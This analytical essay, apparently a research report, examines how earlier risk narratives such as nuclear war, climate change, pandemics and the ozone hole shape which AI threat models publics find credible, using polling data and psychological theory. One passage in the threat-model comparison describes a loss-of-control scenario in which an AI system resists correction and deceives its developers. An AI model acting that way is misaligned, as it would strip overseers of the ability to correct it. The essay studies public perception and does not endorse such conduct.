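# How earlier risk narratives shape which AI threat models publics find credible

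## What a risk narrative is, what a threat model is, and how credibility is measured

A risk narrative is a widely known account of a danger that covers its cause, its course, who is to blame and how to stop it. Nuclear war and climate change have some of the best-known risk narratives, and most people have lived through a pandemic since 2020. Public argument about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) is much newer. Scientists, company leaders and campaigners now describe several ways AI could do great harm, up to human extinction, but their audiences already have firm ideas about what a catastrophe looks like. Those ideas may make some AI dangers easy to believe and others easy to dismiss.

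A threat model is a specific account of how AI could cause harm. The term comes from computer security, where engineers write down who might attack a system and by what route. Four threat models dominate the public debate about AI. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance to plan a cyberattack or design a pathogen. In loss of control, AI systems cause harm by acting against human wishes, and nobody can stop them. An AI race could lead to war if governments that fear a rival's lead rush untested systems into their armed forces or strike before the rival pulls ahead. Slow social harm builds up over years as jobs disappear, false information spreads and privacy shrinks.

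Setting the older dangers beside the AI ones, under the same headings, makes the possible resemblances easier to see.

| Danger | Cause | Course | Usual targets of blame | Usual remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Armed states in a crisis | Hours or days | Political and military leaders | Deterrence, arms treaties |
| Climate change | Greenhouse gases from ordinary economic life | Decades | Fossil fuel companies, governments, consumers | Lower emissions |
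| Pandemic | A new pathogen | Months or years | Health authorities, foreign governments, laboratories | Surveillance, vaccines |
| AI misuse | People with harmful aims | A sudden attack or a long campaign | The users and their suppliers | Limits on access, policing |
| Loss of control of AI | Systems pursuing aims that nobody intended | Disputed, from days to decades | AI developers | Testing, limits on development |
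| War driven by an AI race | Rival states afraid of falling behind | A crisis, then escalation | Governments | Agreements between states |
| Slow social harm from AI | Employers and platforms adopting AI | Years | Companies and governments | Labour policy, regulation |

A war driven by an AI race follows nearly the same story as nuclear war. Slow social harm from AI resembles climate change in its pace and in how blame is spread among many parties. Loss of control fits earlier risk narratives worst, because the agent that does the harm is neither a person nor a force of nature. Only evidence can show whether the public notices these resemblances between narratives, and whether noticing them changes anyone's mind.

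### Four measures of credibility

Pollsters measure belief in a danger in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable, though press coverage tends to treat them as if they were. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates what people think about AI from what they feel about it, and both from how they act. It also finds that the great majority of survey questions about AI are about what people think. The four measures that matter for threat models are judged likelihood, concern, agreement with a statement, and priority among issues.

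Judged likelihood is an estimate of how probable an event is, and it depends heavily on the time frame. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens how likely the human race was to end from any cause. Eighteen percent thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51% within a thousand.

Survey questions about concern are ambiguous. People who say they are "very concerned" about the possibility of extinction may mean that it will probably happen, or only that it would be terrible. The same YouGov survey asked how likely each of nine possible causes was to wipe out humanity, and asked everyone who hadn't called that cause impossible how concerned they were about it. An act of God ranked well ahead of AI on likelihood, with 62% calling it at least somewhat likely compared with 44% for AI, but slightly behind on concern, with 42% at least somewhat concerned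 compared with 46% for AI. The figures date from a few months after the release of ChatGPT and are out of date as a guide to current opinion, but they show that the choice of measure can reverse the order of two dangers.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement in July 2023, and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did so in 2024. Agreeing was easy because respondents did not have to say what should give way to the new priority. The statement also mentions pandemics and nuclear war, so people who agree may be responding to those risks as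 much as expressing a belief about AI. This makes the item a poor way to find out whether narratives about those risks affect belief in AI dangers.

Priority, or salience, is how high an issue ranks among the things people think most important, and AI ranks low. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), published in the US magazine The Argument, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and six percent put AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

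By subtraction, about 2% of voters (1 to 3%, allowing for rounding) both expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue. That is roughly 4 to 11% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, roughly 4 to 7% ranked AI as a top issue. On these numbers, believing that AI will probably cause human extinction made little or no visible difference to whether a voter ranked it as a top issue.

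Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs read the gap as a sign that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it touches their own lives. Jain compared it to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how sharply opinion would shift once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The survey did not test this explanation, and a voter who can choose only two issues, and who worries about prices and a war, can think AI very dangerous and still leave it out. Answers to an open question showed a similar pattern. When Napolitan News Service asked people in June to name the single most important political issue in their own words (*Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters*, 2026), 32% gave an answer about the economy and 10% named Iran. Climate change, which has had decades of publicity, reached 1%, and AI did not have its own category. Low priority is therefore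 weak evidence that people don't find a threat model credible.

### What a choose-three list can and cannot measure

The limit on places matters even more for surveys that compare AI directly with older dangers, because many of them ask respondents to tick no more than three items on a list of possible causes of human extinction. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 US adult citizens that August, 55% ticked nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% a meteor or asteroid and 16% robots or AI. YouGov asked the same question in nine Western countries that month. The share picking AI ranged from 9 to 16% across the countries, and the share picking nuclear war from 53 to 65%.

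The American figure of 16% is the share of respondents who picked AI as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction, not the share who believe AI could cause it. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to end humanity will still leave it off if three other causes seem likelier. Each familiar danger a respondent picks leaves one fewer place for AI. The three-choice limit alone can therefore make old and new dangers appear to compete, even if believing in one does not make people less likely to believe in the other.

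Party differences show how this could mislead. In the August 2025 survey, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats ticked AI, which could suggest that Republicans found AI extinction more believable. But the order reversed when YouGov measured concern about AI separately. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are now concerned about it. Crowding by climate change and pandemics would produce this pattern, since 56% of Democrats ticked climate change and 35% a pandemic, against 12% and 19% of Republicans. The comparison is imperfect because liberals and Democrats are overlapping but not identical groups, concern among liberals has risen from 42% in 2023, and a six-point party gap is close to the limit of what subsamples of a few hundred people can establish.

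The published totals allow a rough check of how much crowding takes place. The shares for every cause in the American survey add up to about 208%, and 10% of respondents answered "don't know", so those who did choose made about 2.3 picks each. For that average to hold, between three in ten and two in three of them must have used all three picks. At least a third therefore had a pick left over. If these people omitted AI, they did not count it among the likeliest causes, because picking it would have displaced nothing.

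A natural experiment from Britain also suggests that crowding is limited. In January 2022, YouGov found that 43% of Britons named nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction, and 42% named climate change. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the share naming nuclear war rose 18 points to 61%. If most respondents had already been using all their picks, that jump should have pushed other causes down, but climate change slipped by only one point and the rest barely moved. The data are old, and AI was a much smaller topic then, but they make it hard to blame the question format for all of AI's low standing.

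The difficulty remains when respondents are not given a list. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked UK respondents to write down, without prompting, the three factors most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI, against 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. An open question still limits respondents to three answers, and it also relies on recall, which favours much-discussed dangers however probable respondents think they are. Psychologists use the term availability for the tendency to judge an event likelier because examples of it come easily to mind, and an open question cannot separate that tendency from a considered ranking.

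Surveys that ask people to choose three dangers are best read as evidence of how the public ranks those dangers. Nuclear war ranks above AI by about forty points, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by dangers competing for only three places. These surveys cannot show how many people find a given AI threat model credible. If AI's share falls while another danger's share rises, that does not prove that fear of one has reduced fear of the other.

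### American opinion in the second half of 2026

Separate questions about AI are a better guide to the level of belief, and the most useful recent set comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Quinnipiac polls by telephone using random digit dialling, which gives people with no interest in online surveys a chance of selection, and its samples regularly exceed 1,000. In a typical survey from May 2026, live interviewers called landlines and mobile phones, spoke English or Spanish as the respondent preferred, and reached 1,316 adults, for a margin of error of 3.4 points. YouGov, by contrast, draws its respondents from a panel of people who have signed up to take surveys.

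In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. With a sample of 1,000 and the same design as in May, the margin of error on the gap between the two main answers would be about seven points, so sampling error would not explain the 19-point lead.

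The second result is the closest thing to a direct contest between misuse and loss of control, but it comes from a forced choice. The 33% are the people who fear autonomous agents *more*, and many of the 52% may fear them too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll published twelve days earlier, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac's two options also leave no separate place for war. A respondent who pictured two governments racing to automate their armies would probably have picked the human answer, so the 52% likely combines narrow misuse with conflict between states. The poll does show that, when asked to choose, more Americans chose human intentions than machine intentions as the thing to fear.

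In September, 73% were concerned about human survival, though only 27% had called extinction likely in early June. Wording explains part of the gap. Being concerned that something "could potentially" happen requires only that one not rule it out, whereas "likely" sets a much higher bar. Other September polls with loose wording also produced high numbers, as in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Events had also changed by September. Quinnipiac polled after public warnings about rogue AI agents, and press reports from mid-September mention warnings from industry figures. No single survey used both wordings at both times, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from wording and how much from events.

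In March 2026 YouGov also found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, a smaller share than were concerned about AI, even though AI is a technology. YouGov had found a similar inconsistency in April 2023, when 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity and 43% about humanity ending at all. The company's analysts attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. A named cause is easier to picture, so merely mentioning AI in a question can raise the concern the question is meant to measure.

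Small changes of emphasis affected answers less than switching from a rating to a ranking, or from "could" to "likely". In 2023 YouGov surveyed 20,810 adults about their concern over AI and extinction, straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks" from AI. When it later dropped that question and listed AI alongside eight other dangers, the level of concern stayed at 46%. YouGov also randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support for the pause was 57% with the plain version, 61% when the question cited supporters' fears, and 60% when it cited both supporters and critics.

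Answers about jobs vary even less between surveys. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, written for the Pew Research Center, found that 71% of US adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Five percent expect more jobs. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the survey reached 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. In March 2026, 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to decrease job opportunities, though the question had no 20-year horizon. In August 2025, 62% of YouGov's respondents said AI would destroy more jobs than it created. These three results are within nine points of one another despite the different wordings, while results on extinction range from 27 to 73%. This is probably because people know what losing a job is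 and can imagine it without a description in the question.

Even here, people can believe a harm is likely without being worried about it, because they expect it to affect someone else. In the same YouGov survey, only 22% of working Americans were very or fairly worried about AI's effect on their current job.

### The claim to test

These results set the baseline. Americans are widely concerned about AI and human survival, they fear people with AI more than AI alone, they expect job losses by a large majority, and hardly any of them vote on it. Opinion may have reached this state without any help from older dangers. The hypothesis that risk narratives matter makes a stronger claim, and it can be put in a testable form: knowledge of danger A changes belief in AI scenario B, other things equal. In terms of a comparison,

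effect of A on B = average belief in B among people who know A − average belief in B among otherwise similar people who do not.

An earlier risk narrative can make AI threats more or less credible. Familiarity with nuclear war might make a war driven by an AI race easier to imagine, or it might make every AI scenario seem mild by comparison. An earlier narrative can also raise concern without changing how likely people think a threat is or how much priority they give it. A finding that "climate change makes people take AI seriously" therefore means little unless we know which AI scenario and which of the four measures it refers to.

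It is hard to isolate the effect of an older risk narrative on which AI threat models people find credible. In YouGov's 2023 survey, one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, and 17% were not concerned about any. Such people create a correlation between fear of nuclear war and fear of AI simply by being anxious or calm in general, so a correlation across individuals cannot show that one fear affects the other. Random assignment could, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to have grown up during the Cold War or in a country that gave up nuclear power, and almost every adult in a rich country already knows something about nuclear war and climate change. Researchers can instead remind a randomly chosen half of a sample about an older danger just before asking about AI, which tests the effect of having the danger in mind rather than the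 effect of knowing about it. They can also compare generations or countries with different histories, but these groups differ in many other ways. Or they can measure opinion before and after an event such as the invasion of Ukraine, but other news moves opinion at the same time.

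## How people understand a new danger through a familiar one

Psychologists have described three processes through which knowledge of an older danger could change belief in an AI scenario. People may place the new danger in a category they already use, reason about it by analogy, or judge it likely because they can picture it easily. The processes can work together, but they lead to different expectations about which AI threat models an older danger would make credible.

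### Anchoring

The French social psychologist Serge Moscovici set out the theory of social representations in a 1961 book on how psychoanalysis had passed from the clinic into everyday conversation. He asked what happens to a scientific idea when people with no training in the science start to use it. Part of his answer was that people make sense of a strange thing by naming it and placing it in a familiar category, which he called anchoring. They also give the abstract idea a concrete form, such as an image, which he called objectification. *Social Representations of Threatening Phenomena* (Smith, O'Connor and Joffe, 2015), a review of research on epidemics, climate change and earthquakes, describes these two processes as the usual explanation of how the public understands a new danger.

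When people put something in a category, they expect it to behave like other things in that category. Someone who thinks of AI as a weapon will expect the danger to come from whoever holds it and will look to governments to control it, while someone who thinks of it as a consumer product will expect faults and recalls. Neither has to study AI to reach these conclusions, and their categories may have come from news coverage or conversation.

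People also tend to blame new dangers on those they already distrust. Smith and colleagues report that many societies blamed AIDS on groups they already condemned, including gay men, sex workers and drug users, and that the groups blamed varied with the local hierarchy. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10, Malaysian pig farmers, who were anxious about their own exposure, exaggerated the risk to sex workers, gay people and homeless people. Londoners who discussed climate change with researchers blamed the United States, China and India. Sometimes people blame the powerful: the British public attributed MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection common in hospitals, to the government's neglect of the health service. If AI dangers follow this pattern, audiences should more readily accept stories in which a foreign rival, a criminal or a distrusted company does the harm. In stories about losing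 control of AI, people can blame the company, but the machine itself belongs to no group they are used to blaming.

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works, and sorted the answers into 20 groups. Some people compared AI to a tool or a brain, others to a god or a thief. Overall, the answers portrayed AI as warm and competent, and the metaphors became more human-like over the study period. The data are now dated, and a question about how AI works is a poor way to bring out fears about it, but the answers suggest that many people started from the idea of an instrument or a helper.

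Experts and executives often compare AI to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the comparison as particularly prevalent in academic, policy and public discussion. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discuss why AI's leading figures like it so much. Even so, perhaps few members of the public would make the comparison unprompted.

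### Analogical mapping

In 1983 the American psychologist Dedre Gentner explained analogy as a mapping from a familiar domain, the source, to an unfamiliar one, the target. The mapping carries over the relations between objects but not the objects' own properties. Her best-known example compares an atom to the solar system. People who understand the comparison infer that electrons go round the nucleus because it attracts them, as the sun attracts the planets, but they don't infer that the nucleus is hot and yellow. Gentner added that people prefer to carry over connected systems of relations, especially causal ones, a preference she called systematicity.

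A person who understands AI risk by analogy with nuclear weapons starts with a chain of causes they already know, in which rivalry between states leads to an arms build-up, the build-up makes each crisis more dangerous, and a crisis can turn into war. They then replace the missiles with AI systems and keep the rival states. Finally, they use what they know about nuclear weapons to fill gaps in what they know about AI. For example, they infer that because arms treaties reduced the nuclear danger, a treaty ought to reduce the AI danger. This last step is useful because it lets them reach a conclusion about something they have never studied, but it is risky because they have learned nothing about AI in the process.

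Gentner and her colleagues later found that the features that bring an earlier case to mind differ from those that make it a sound comparison. Participants read a set of stories and, some days later, a second set. The new stories mostly reminded them of old ones with similar characters and settings, but the same participants rated stories with the same causal structure as better matches. So an AI scenario that involves a laboratory, an explosion or a foreign enemy may remind people of an old danger that shares that feature, even if the two have very different causes.

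Comparisons can also affect which remedies people favour. In experiments that Cheng and colleagues cite, people who read about crime as a "virus" infecting a city were more inclined towards rehabilitation than people who read about it as a "beast" preying on the city. Other researchers who ran versions of this experiment found no effect, so these experiments are weak evidence that a single word can change policy preferences.

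### Availability

In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, participants listened to a list of 39 names. Some heard 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard the reverse. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names, which were easier to recall.

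Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group rated the outcome it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Students who imagined catching it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Students who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as disorientation and an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it. Trying to imagine a danger can therefore make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture.

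The second result matters for AI because the public has seen no AI catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the arguments that speakers make about AI risk, and six of them held that complacency and denial are delaying work on safety, partly because nothing terrible has happened yet. Their argument relies on availability but doesn't test it. The same reasoning implies that people would find a war driven by an AI race more credible than loss of control. They already have pictures of nuclear war from Hiroshima, missile tests and decades of films, and they can reuse those pictures to imagine a war that AI helps to start.

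A vivid story about AI would make an AI scenario seem more likely even to someone who had never heard of nuclear weapons, because availability does not require a new danger to resemble a familiar one. Anchoring and analogical mapping, however, depend on what people already know.

### How the ozone hole shaped ideas of climate change

In one well-documented case, the public understood climate change partly through the ozone hole. In the 1970s scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and other products, destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that filters out the sun's ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and climate change became a public issue soon afterwards. Its main cause is the burning of fossil fuels, which releases carbon dioxide that traps heat. The two problems are only slightly connected physically.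 CFCs also trap heat, but they contribute far less to warming than carbon dioxide does.

For *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming*, Kempton conducted 14 long interviews around the end of 1989, mostly in a socially mixed township in New Jersey. Ten of the 12 people in the main group had heard of the greenhouse effect, about the same proportion as in a national survey, but they had fitted it into things they already knew about. Most often they thought of the ozone layer, though some thought of air pollution, trees producing oxygen, or ordinary temperature differences between seasons and places. When asked what he had heard about the greenhouse effect, one man talked about ozone and pressurised cans. A college graduate who often discussed the subject with scientists said that burning fossil fuels changes the climate "because we are making the ozone layer disappear".

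During one interview, a man whom Kempton calls John substituted the ozone problem for the greenhouse effect, which he said he had heard nothing about. The interviewers gave him a short talk that mentioned the greenhouse effect about eight times and ozone once, to say that they would not discuss ozone. When they asked about cars that did not cause the greenhouse effect, John replied that manufacturers had already changed petrol to "cut down the ozone effect". Since he had started with no view on global warming, he must have made the connection to ozone himself.

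The familiar categories led people to the wrong remedies. Nine interviewees said enough for Kempton to judge how they reasoned, and six of them treated warming as ordinary air pollution. One proposed a very fine filter for the worst sources, which would not solve the problem. Others feared that cutting down forests would leave people without oxygen. Most did not connect warming with energy use, though they easily understood the link once the interviewers explained it. Kempton thought this mattered for policy. The federal government was promoting a large tree-planting programme while doing nothing about energy, which made more sense under the lay understanding of warming than under the scientific one.

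The same categories also made global warming easy to believe. Kempton's interviewees readily accepted that human activity could alter the weather, and many said they had already seen it change. Three blamed space launches, and one man blamed atomic bomb tests for more violent storms, a belief that had been widespread in the early 1960s, when the United States was testing intensively. Kempton concluded that Americans were inclined to believe that human activities they thought unnatural or immoral disturb the weather. In this small sample, people found global warming credible partly because they misunderstood it.

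Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, argued that the ozone threat came with simple metaphors from popular culture and gave people a sense of immediate, concrete risk, and that climate change had neither advantage. *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* adds that satellite data became a picture of a dark hole over the South Pole, that the hole let in rays that caused skin cancer, and that people could give up spray cans without changing how they lived. The ozone problem had reached the public about a decade before climate change did, so its images and vocabulary were ready for people to use in understanding the newer danger.

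People continued to confuse the ozone hole with climate change. Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues (1994) found this again in exploratory interviews for *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*. In a later American survey, described in Skeptical Science's *75% of Americans want to see climate change taught in schools*, 73% thought the ozone hole contributed at least a little to climate change. In Spain, the share who agreed that climate change is a consequence of the ozone hole rose from 59% in 2000 to 71.1% in 2013, even as the science became much clearer. Many Spaniards also named cancer as the main health threat from climate change. That belief makes sense only if the ozone hole is part of the mechanism, which suggests that people had carried over a chain of causes and effects along with the name.

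Agreement with a ready-made statement probably exaggerates how many people hold the belief, since some respondents will agree with anything that sounds plausible. Loose association may also explain some of the agreement. Open University teaching material on media coverage describes respondents who picked both the ozone hole and nuclear power stations from a list of possible causes of climate change, although news reports had blamed neither. An analogy with ozone would not explain the choice of nuclear power stations. More likely, these respondents had put climate change in a general category of environmental harm and then chose everything else in that category. Anchoring can therefore lead people to the wrong causes even when they haven't worked through an analogy.

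People can also carry over a remedy from a familiar problem. For *How the public engages in climate change*, Smith and Joffe (2013) asked 56 Londoners in 2008 for their first thoughts about global warming and then interviewed them. Recycling, a familiar answer to a different environmental problem, figured prominently in the solutions they described. If AI follows the same course, an older danger could make people more concerned about an AI threat model but mislead them about its cause and remedy. A poll that measured only concern would not detect the mistake.

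### Three narratives against four threat models

The ozone case suggests comparing narratives feature by feature. Five features seem most likely to carry over to a new danger: how fast the harm arrives, whether anyone intends it, who or what causes it, how easily people can see it, and what could stop it. Nuclear war is deliberate and unmistakable. Climate change is a by-product of what almost everyone does and shows up mainly in statistics. Hardly anyone intends a pandemic, and the pathogen copies itself and spreads unseen at first, so early detection and containment matter most.

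| AI threat model | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Fits on speed, intent and visibility. Differs on actor, since a small group could do it. Fits partly on remedy, since both call for limits on access | Little fit | Fits partly on remedy. If the misuse is a designed pathogen, fits on almost everything except intent |
| Loss of control | Fits on speed, in the fast versions only | Fits on intent, as a by-product of business, and on speed in the slow versions | Fits on intent, visibility and remedy. Fits partly on actor, as something non-human that spreads |
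| War driven by an AI race | Fits on all five | Fits partly on remedy, since states must agree to hold back | Little fit |
| Slow social harm | Little fit | Fits on all five | Fits on intent only |

These entries are judgements about how the stories usually go, and a reader who tells a story differently will fill in some cells differently. The entries still lead to predictions that evidence could prove wrong.

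People who are most familiar with the danger of nuclear war should find it easiest to believe in a sudden AI catastrophe caused by states or enemies. The nuclear narrative should help them much less to imagine a machine that acts for itself, because a warhead has no aims of its own. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, more Americans feared humans using AI than autonomous agents. This result fits the prediction, but it fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that people have far more experience with harmful people than with harmful machines.

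Familiarity with climate change should make slow social harm from AI more credible and direct blame towards companies and consumers. It may also lead people to expect decades of warning, which would be a serious error if AI harms arrive faster.

Of the three narratives, the pandemic column matches loss of control on the most features but lacks the central one, so memories of 2020 might help people take only part of that threat model seriously. In a typical loss-of-control scenario, a system resists correction because correction would interfere with what it is trying to do. A virus has no plans and no intentions to hide from a doctor. On Gentner's account, people draw inferences about a new case from what the familiar one contains. Someone who reasons from a pandemic should therefore find it plausible that AI systems could copy themselves across the internet, but less plausible that they could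 deceive their developers. Polls that treat loss of control as a single scenario would miss that difference.

Someone who reasons from nuclear weapons might overestimate how well inspections would work on AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) says both technologies could cause irreversible harm, but fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. A Chinese news report on the physicist Daniel Holz's comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project, 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), lists further differences. Private companies build AI, whereas governments built the bomb; developers often cannot explain their models' decisions; and AI has no counterpart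 to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

A randomised reminder could separate these processes from general anxiety, which would raise belief in every danger at once. The quantity of interest is

difference = (effect of a nuclear reminder on belief in war driven by an AI race) − (effect of the same reminder on belief in loss of control).

The difference should be close to zero if nuclear reminders simply make people more anxious, and positive if the nuclear narrative gives more credibility to the scenarios it resembles. Asking people about remedies would help explain a positive result. Analogical mapping and anchoring both predict that the reminder will also increase support for nuclear-style measures, such as treaties and inspections, while availability alone predicts a change in judged likelihood but no particular change in the preferred remedy.

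### Nuclear war or nuclear winter

People may not all mean the same thing by "nuclear war", though the table assumes they do. In February 2024 Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Harvests could fail even in countries that did not fight.

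They criticised the one-sentence statement of 2023 that set extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Comparing AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack, they wrote, repeats the all-or-nothing thinking of the early Cold War and ignores what scientists later learned about nuclear danger. They preferred to think of AI as a disruption whose uncertain effects cascade from one global system to another. Their examples were harms already under way: disinformation that spreads distrust, algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that weaken democratic debate.

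This reverses the nuclear column of the table. Nuclear winter builds up after the attack, does its worst damage through food and climate, and harms people whom nobody meant to attack. In these ways it resembles slow social harm, which the blast version fits worst. Of two people who fear nuclear war and think AI is like it, one could expect a sudden catastrophe and the other a gradual breakdown of the systems they rely on. A survey testing the table's predictions would therefore have to ask what respondents picture when they think of nuclear war.

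The nuclear-winter comparison has its own gaps. A nuclear winter begins with a deliberate attack, while the harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack list do not. Their version also barely covers autonomous systems, so it helps people picture loss of control no better than the blast version does. The science of nuclear winter is also disputed on one important point. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) has since asked experts whether a limited nuclear exchange could stay below the threshold for nuclear winter, or whether the risk of escalation makes that threshold meaningless.

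Writers have drawn different lessons from the history of nuclear weapons. Kluth (2026), in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks Cold War ideas about nuclear weapons can help people understand the AI threat. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* rejected the comparison because it implies fatalism. Nordhaus and Lynas (2025), in *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate*, link nuclear war and climate to argue that politicians should treat nuclear war as the far more imminent threat.

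AI can also be linked to nuclear war directly, without any analogy. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could help cause one by amplifying leaders' cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding decision-makers with information during a crisis. In that scenario the weapons, the states and the fear of escalation are unchanged, and AI only makes a known failure more likely. Audiences need little new knowledge to follow it, so the theory implies that it should be among the easiest AI dangers to believe. Slovic and Lin's article doesn't test this prediction, since it is an argument about risk, not a study of public belief.

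### Simulated experience

None of the three older narratives depicts a machine pursuing its own aims. People might still be able to imagine one with help, and an experiment from October 2026 tested a method that could provide it, though on other subjects. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a short story about their own lives under some future event. Participants answered questions about themselves, and AI agents used the answers to write an opening and plan a plot. Whenever participants paused, the agents suggested the next few words, which participants could reject. Participants spent about six or seven minutes writing.

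The researchers ran two randomised experiments with American adults. In the first, with 1,007 people, some used a writing tool to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, with 894 people, some used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. In each experiment, one comparison group read a professionally written story, and the other used the tool to write about an unrelated fantasy, such as meeting a celebrity.

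The simulations made the risks feel closer, by nearly the same amount each time. When asked whether the issue felt relevant and easy to imagine, the writers scored 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations higher than the readers, and 0.80 and 0.90 higher than the fantasy writers. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are.) The effect on policy attitudes was less consistent. The writers supported satellite security more than the two comparison groups did, by 0.54 and 0.67 standard deviations. For science funding the differences were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the smaller one could have arisen by chance.

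Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer views on science funding, the subject of the first experiment, than on the subject of the second. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's attitudes to it. In the first experiment, the simulation barely changed the attitudes of people who were already familiar with the subject. But the second experiment also used seven attitude questions instead of two, and its comparison story described a satellite attack, while the first experiment's told of a girl cured of cancer. The researchers did not vary how settled people's views were, so their explanation fits the results but is not proven.

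If the explanation is right, simulations should work best on AI dangers that have had little coverage, and less well on extinction, which is now a familiar subject of argument. Simulations can also seem implausible. This was the most common complaint in the satellite experiment, accounting for 29 of 78 substantive criticisms, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The specific details that made the scenario vivid also gave people something to reject. Other participants in both experiments said they had concentrated on their own predicament and lost sight of the policy.

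The researchers measured closeness and support immediately after the task, but did not ask how likely people thought the event was. Someone can feel that a satellite attack would upset their life and still think it improbable. So the experiments do not show whether people who wrote a simulation of a loss of control would then find it more likely, or less likely because they had tried to imagine it and failed, as the students did with the illness that had vague symptoms.

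## How dreaded and how unfamiliar AI seems beside other hazards

In the mechanisms described so far, people carry something over from one older danger to AI. Risk researchers also compare dangers more directly, by having people rate dozens of hazards on the same scales and seeing which ones get similar ratings. The hazards rated most like AI indicate what kind of danger it seems to be, even to people who have never consciously compared it with anything.

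### From nine scales to two factors

The method grew out of attempts in the 1970s to explain why many people felt safer in a car than near a nuclear reactor, even though cars killed far more people. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough*, looked for the explanation in features of the hazards other than their death tolls. They questioned 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power.

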